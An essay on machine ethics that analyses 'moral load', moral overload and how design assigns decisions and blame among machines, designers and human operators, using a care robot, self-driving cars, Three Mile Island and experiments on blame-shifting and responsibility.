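Comparing machines with average drivers is a sensible way to judge whether replacing those drivers would reduce injuries. It is a poor way to judge a single collision, because the average includes much bad driving. In Sarkar and colleagues' recordings, 190 of the 286 drivers were doing something else while driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

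Even a careful driver is the wrong model for some of what a machine does. Nobody would program a car to wait 1.5 seconds before braking just to match human reaction time. American negligence law already expects people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it, and the same principle could apply to a car that detects a child sooner than any driver could. If a car is worse than people at something, such as working out what a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars imply, it should drive more slowly to compensate.

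Habit, fear and the limits of their reactions mostly determine what people do in the last second before a crash, and there is little reason to design machines to copy it. What people do before an emergency, such as slowing down near a school or agreeing on a triage protocol, is a much better guide.

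## What is "moral load", and how does design decide who carries it?

The designers of a triage protocol make a decision years earlier that a paramedic would otherwise have to make. The makers of a care robot can shift decisions in the same way, and "moral load" is a natural name for what they shift. The phrase has no settled definition. The closest established term is "moral overload", which engineers use for having more obligations than one can meet. *Conceptualizing moral health for military moral injury care* instead uses that term for a person whose moral functioning suffers because they take on more than their fair share of responsibility for harm. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, write of "morally (over)loaded choice situations", which places the load in the situation rather than the person.

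Moral load could mean at least three things:

- *stakes*: how much someone stands to lose in the situation
- *discretion*: how much of the moral deciding the design gives to the machine
- *burden*: how much blame or distress falls on people

A system's discretion, the stakes of its decisions and the burden it carries can vary separately. When a computer blocked Colin Allen's credit card, it had almost complete discretion, but the stakes were low and the burden amounted to a telephone call. The program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen handled matters of life and death, but it had no discretion to send an ambulance, and the burden stayed with the dispatcher. In Tempe, where a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the software was driving, but much of the blame fell on the person behind the wheel.

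The burden also includes both blame and distress, and a person can carry one without the other. *What Do We Have to Lose?* (Frank, 2019) describes research on "moral distress" among nurses, the pain of knowing what a patient needs and being unable to provide it because of hospital policy, lack of time or a reluctant superior. Nobody blames these nurses, but some become numb to ethical problems and some think of leaving the profession. An executive might accept the blame for a robot's mistake and feel no distress. So if a manufacturer advertises that its robot lightens the moral load on nurses, a hospital should ask whether the robot takes over decisions, blame or distress, because it could take over the decisions and leave nurses with the other two.

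### More obligations than options

Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, take their definition of overload from the economist Timur Kuran. An agent has a set of options, X, which physical and practical limits determine. It also has several values, each of which sets a minimum that an option must reach. The acceptable options are:

Xₘ = {x in X : vᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for every value i}

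Here vᵢ(x) is how well option x realises value i, and tᵢ is the minimum for that value. The agent is overloaded when Xₘ is empty.

The care robot that cannot reach its supervisor is in this position. Suppose one value requires pain relief within half an hour and another requires a clinician's approval for every dose. Giving the medicine immediately satisfies only the first, and waiting satisfies only the second. But if the robot could reach a doctor some other way within ten minutes, calling that doctor would satisfy both.

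Scheutz's repaired decision rule could produce the same empty set, so he looked for a better way to choose among bad options. Van den Hoven and colleagues would first ask whether an engineer could add a good option.

Van den Hoven and colleagues base this on the philosopher Ruth Marcus's principle that people should arrange their lives so that they can do everything they ought to do. One way to follow it is to avoid making two promises that conflict. Another is to invent something. In their example, new neighbours invite a couple to a house-warming party, but the couple have a baby and cannot find a babysitter. An ancient Greek couple would have had to neglect one obligation, but a modern couple can take a baby monitor next door. The article concludes that engineers have a higher-order duty to make sure that users of their products can do what they ought to do.

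An easier way to make Xₘ non-empty is to lower the thresholds. If the care service decided that three hours of severe pain is acceptable, the robot's dilemma would disappear, but nothing would change for the patient. Van den Hoven and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always makes it less demanding. A claim that a new design has removed a dilemma is therefore worth checking against the old thresholds.

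New options can also bring new obligations. Nuclear power supplies energy reliably with low greenhouse gas emissions, but people who use it have to think about whoever will live near the waste in thousands of years. Prenatal tests give parents a painful choice they didn't have before. Some shortages also have social rather than technical causes. Van den Hoven and colleagues note that world hunger is arguably due more to the distribution of food, income and land than to a lack of production, so a better harvester may do little to reduce it.

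Ishmaev and colleagues, writing during the pandemic, add that people sometimes present a choice as a dilemma when it isn't one. Governments and companies often framed contact tracing as a choice between health and privacy. Because of privacy concerns, Norway, Lithuania and Germany abandoned apps that collected data centrally, while apps that recorded little Bluetooth data and stored none of it centrally won more users in Europe. The example shows that privacy and tracing were not simple alternatives, but it doesn't prove that the more popular apps slowed the virus. Ishmaev and colleagues stress how little evidence there was that such tools worked.

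### Where can a designer put a decision?

If no new option removes the conflict, somebody or something still has to decide. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, describes four ways of arranging this:

- *Human control.* A person decides, either by supervising the machine, as a pilot supervises an autopilot, or with the machine watching over the person like a "guardian angel".
- *Regulation.* The surroundings constrain the machine so that it never gets into a dilemma, as on a smart highway that controls the vehicles using it.
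- *An artificial moral agent.* The machine evaluates the moral consequences itself and can explain its choice in moral terms.
- *Chance.* The machine picks at random, on the theory that if choosing between two wrongs is objectionable, it is better not to choose deliberately.

Each arrangement also determines who has to answer for the result. Dignum separates accountability, which includes explaining, taking blame and paying damages, from responsibility, which means being in charge or being the cause. Both fall to the user under human control and to institutions under regulation. Dignum is less consistent about the artificial moral agent. In one place the machine is responsible but not accountable, and in another its explanations make it accountable too. The first version is more plausible, because a robot that explains an overdose perfectly still cannot compensate the patient's family.

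Dignum also says that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible when a machine chooses at random, but this excuses the designers too easily, since someone decided to install a lottery and chose when to use it. Choosing at random is reasonable when the claims are equal, as they were for the two identical stand-ins in Winfield's experiment, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether a patient in agony gets a harmless painkiller.

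### Redesigning the care robot

The care robot's makers have at least four ways to deal with the morning when the supervisor doesn't answer. The patient's pain is the same under all of them, so the stakes are too, and the situation remains morally charged. But only the last design gives the robot a moral role.

| Design | Who decides about the dose | Who answers for it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
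| Standing prescription with a dose limit | A doctor, in advance | The doctor for the prescription, the manufacturer for counting doses correctly | Pain that outlasts the limit, or that has a new cause |
| Second communication line | The same supervisor as before | The supervisor, and the care service for keeping the lines working | A failure that affects both lines, or a supervisor who is asleep |
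| Another person on call | Whoever is on duty | That person for the judgement, the care service for staffing | Several patients who need help at once |
| Discretion for the robot | The robot, within whatever limits its makers set | The manufacturer and the care service | Cases in which the robot is confident and wrong |

The standing prescription comes closest to what Dignum calls regulation. It is probably the best first step, because the doctor can consider the patient's other medicines and kidney function without hurry. But if it allows one tablet every six hours, and the patient takes one at four in the morning and the pain returns at seven, the robot can't give another until ten. The robot could also do harm by following the prescription, if the new pain comes from a heart attack and the tablet delays a call for an ambulance.

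A second line to the supervisor helps most when it fails independently of the first. Suppose the patient needs something outside the prescription once a week, and the first line is down 2% of the time. About once a year, the robot will be unable to reach the supervisor when it needs to. Adding a second line that fails equally often, for unrelated reasons, reduces this to about once in 48 years. But if half the failures are power cuts that affect both lines, it will happen about once every two years, unless a battery keeps one of the lines working.

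Putting someone else on call moves the problem to the staff rota. If one nurse covers 100 homes, and each home needs one 20-minute call a week, the nurse will be busy for 2,000 of the week's 10,080 minutes, so about one call in five will have to wait. A manager who will never speak to the patients has decided how long some of them will be in pain by setting the number of homes at 100.

Discretion looks risky by comparison, but the risk depends on the rest of the design. Suppose the robot misjudges whether a drug is safe in one case out of 100. If 10,000 such robots each decided once a week without consulting anyone, they would make about 5,200 mistakes a year. If each decided only when both lines were down, once every two years, they would make about 50 a year with the same competence. To know how good a machine's moral reasoning must be, a designer first has to know how often the machine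 will have to use it.

Fifty mistakes may still be too many. The makers could reduce them further by limiting the robot to single doses of drugs that this patient has taken safely before. The robot should also report every such decision as soon as a line is working again. Reporting doesn't help a patient who has already had the wrong drug, but it lets the care service discover if its lines fail more often than it thought.

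### The nearest person takes the blame

Three of the four designs keep a person involved, and that person may end up with more blame than control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the system and the more distant people who built and managed it.

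One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as its designers had intended. Then a relief valve jammed open and the cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

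Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the control room's designers had not given them the information they needed, and that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. All of these people had some control over what happened, but the public mostly saw the operators.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder case for the concept. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber, the company testing the car. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber's safety procedures, but it also found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not a blameless scapegoat. Elish's idea applies even to an operator who is partly at fault, as long as her share of the blame is larger than her share of the control. The job of watching a machine that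 hardly ever needs help also makes lapses of attention very likely.

The nurse on call for the care robot could easily become a crumple zone. Suppose she gets a message on her phone that a patient is in pain, with buttons to approve or refuse a dose. She has four other calls waiting and cannot see the patient's chart. If the dose does harm, she will be on record as the qualified nurse who approved it. To make her approval meaningful, the designers would have to give her the chart, time to read it, and a third choice, such as speaking to the patient.

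### Does delegating to a machine shift blame?

Elish describes blame moving from a system to a person, but it may also move the other way. When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017 and Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies cannot hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether blame can be shifted to machines in this way.

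The 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on their own answers or on someone else's. For 76 of them, the alternative was another person in the room, and for 73 it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The computer drew one of the ten puzzles at random, and the affected participant got the bonus only if the answer was right. Affected participants also stated, for every possible case, how much they would add to or subtract from the decision-maker's pay, up to 40 units (€4). The average amounts added were:

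| Alternative | Outcome | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Good | 20.28 | 20.94 | .72 |
| Human | Bad | 7.29 | 8.26 | .56 |
| Machine | Good | 23.78 | 27.00 | .11 |
| Machine | Bad | 8.53 | 12.96 | .04 |

After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to the machine received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on themselves. Delegating to a human made almost no difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto machines but not onto other people.

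The evidence for this is thin. The p-values come from comparing delegating with not delegating, separately for humans and machines. They do not show whether the 4.43-unit advantage of delegating to a machine is significantly larger than the 0.97-unit advantage of delegating to a human, a difference worth about 35 cents. People who delegated to the machine also received 3.22 units more after a *good* outcome, so participants may have approved of using the machine whatever the outcome. The abstract refers to decision-makers ridding themselves of guilt, but the experiment measured how others rewarded them, not how guilty they felt.

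Participants made little attempt to exploit any such advantage, though a company's lawyers might try harder. Fifty-six percent delegated to the machine and 46% to the human, a difference that could be due to chance. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate.

### Choices that leave people feeling responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people how responsible they felt. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a broken camera or bad weather. In each, the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An apparently intelligent support system marked actions as unsafe by greying them out, leaving six, four, two or one depending on the group. The correct action was always among those left, except in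 the last emergency, when the researchers made the drone crash whatever the participant did.

Participants with only one available action felt clearly less responsible for a crash than the others. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to causing it. There was no significant difference between participants with two, four and six actions. Performance followed the same pattern, with only the single-action group making significantly better decisions.

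The restriction improved safety only when it left nothing to decide, which is a problem for anyone who wants people to supervise machines both safely and responsibly. Faas and colleagues more hopefully conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also note that a company could abuse this by leaving operators a choice that makes no difference. For instance, every group could reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone.

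The result needs some caution because people with one option made fewer mistakes in the first nine rounds. They had therefore seen fewer crashes before they filled in the questionnaire, which might account for part of the difference. The drone task also had no real consequences. And a feeling of responsibility can be mistaken. No available action could have prevented the final crash, yet people who had been able to choose still felt responsible. A nurse with two buttons might feel the same about a death that neither button could have prevented.

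### Should machines take tragic choices away from people?

If feeling responsible can be so painful and so poorly related to control, perhaps people would be better off without some of it. John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, defends this view. Philosophers usually treat a "responsibility gap", harm by a machine for which nobody is properly responsible, as a problem to solve. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome:

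1. Some choices are tragic. Moral obligations conflict, and whichever one a person sacrifices leaves a moral stain that no calculation removes.
2. People cope in three ways. They persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, they hand it to someone else, or they make it and live with the consequences. All three have costs.
3. Handing the choice to a machine avoids some of the usual costs of handing it over.
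4. People get this benefit only if they accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the choice.

A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50, might calculate that saving the younger one would produce more years of healthy life. Danaher thinks the older patient's death would still trouble the doctor, and that it should. If a consultant leaves the choice to a junior colleague, the colleague bears that distress instead, but a machine given the choice would feel none.

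Danaher makes this claim only for some cases, and admits that some machines make tragic choices more burdensome. A program that recommends a patient and waits for the doctor's signature would do this, because the doctor would have to approve a choice that leaves the other patient to die. A machine that decided alone would spare the doctor, but the hospital would still have to choose the machine's rule. Danaher's argument is strongest where a committee can agree on the rule in calm conditions and share the discomfort, so that no single doctor bears it at the bedside.

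Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, is concerned with high-stakes decisions by people who have a duty towards the person affected, such as a judge passing sentence or a doctor withholding treatment. The argument is roughly:

1. Everyone is owed recognition as a person of equal moral worth.
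2. When a decision will transform someone's life, recognition requires that someone who grasps what it means for that particular person endorses it and takes responsibility for it.
3. A machine cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such a decision to a machine wrongs the person affected, even if the machine decides correctly.

Susienka adds that people who stop making hard decisions lose the habit of asking whether the rules behind those decisions are just. A judge who has to send someone to prison for life may start to wonder whether the law should require it.

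Some of the supporting points are weaker than the main argument. Susienka objects that machines judge people by statistics about others, and says that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. But a doctor who expects a treatment to fail also relies on other patients' results, and ignoring those results would be reckless. A person can also sign a life-changing decision without recognising anybody, as an overworked official may do every day.

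The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Susienka excludes very urgent decisions, and Danaher doesn't claim that every decision is tragic. They disagree about the doctor with the ventilator, because Danaher focuses on what the choice does to the doctor and Susienka on what the patient is owed. A hospital could reasonably let a published rule decide who gets the ventilator, then have a doctor who knows the case explain the decision to the family and hear their objections. But if this doctor has no power to reopen the decision, the hospital has made the doctor a crumple zone, taking the family's blame for a decision the doctor can't change.

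Another reason not to remove all the distress is that, as Van den Hoven and colleagues argue, the guilt left over from a dilemma motivates people to prevent the next one. A doctor who has had to choose between two patients will demand another ventilator. If a machine makes the choice and nobody feels anything, the hospital may never hear that demand. Frank considers, but ultimately rejects, the related worry that technology that made moral life easy would also stop moral progress. That conclusion assumes the technology gets morality right, which no hospital can take for granted. Still, distress also drives nurses out of their jobs. A monthly count of the times a machine had to choose between patients would alert the hospital without hurting anyone, provided that somebody had to read it and respond.

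### Letting the user choose

So far, designers, doctors and managers have shared out the decisions. The philosopher Jason Millar argues in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015) that some of these decisions belong to users. For example, an implanted defibrillator restarts a failing heart with an electric shock. A patient who is dying of something else may not want that, so designers who make the device always deliver the shock have made a moral decision for the patient. Millar compares them with doctors who treat patients without their consent. Medicine has largely abandoned this paternalism, and he thinks engineering should too.

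Millar extends the argument to a self-driving car that is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill its passenger. He doubts that the manufacturer has the authority to decide whether the passenger should die.

The defibrillator is a much better example than the tunnel because the patient's own life is at stake and the shock affects hardly anyone else. In the tunnel, a setting that protects the passenger kills a child who never agreed to it. People can consent to risks to themselves, but that gives them no right to impose risks on others. At most, passengers might have the right to choose a setting that protects the child.

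For the care robot, Millar's argument suggests that the patient, whom all four redesigns overlooked, could decide beforehand how much pain she is willing to bear to stay alert, and whether she would rather take a familiar drug without approval or wait. Hospitals already trust patients with decisions like this. After an operation, many patients judge for themselves when the pain is too much and press a button on a pump to get painkillers, up to a safe limit that the doctor has set.

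When users are given a choice, they may come to regret it, and the company can blame them for the result. A form with 40 settings, which a frightened patient signs on the day the robot arrives, would mainly protect the manufacturer. It would be better to ask her a few questions she can understand, let her change her answers whenever she likes, and have a nurse go through them with her again when her illness gets worse.
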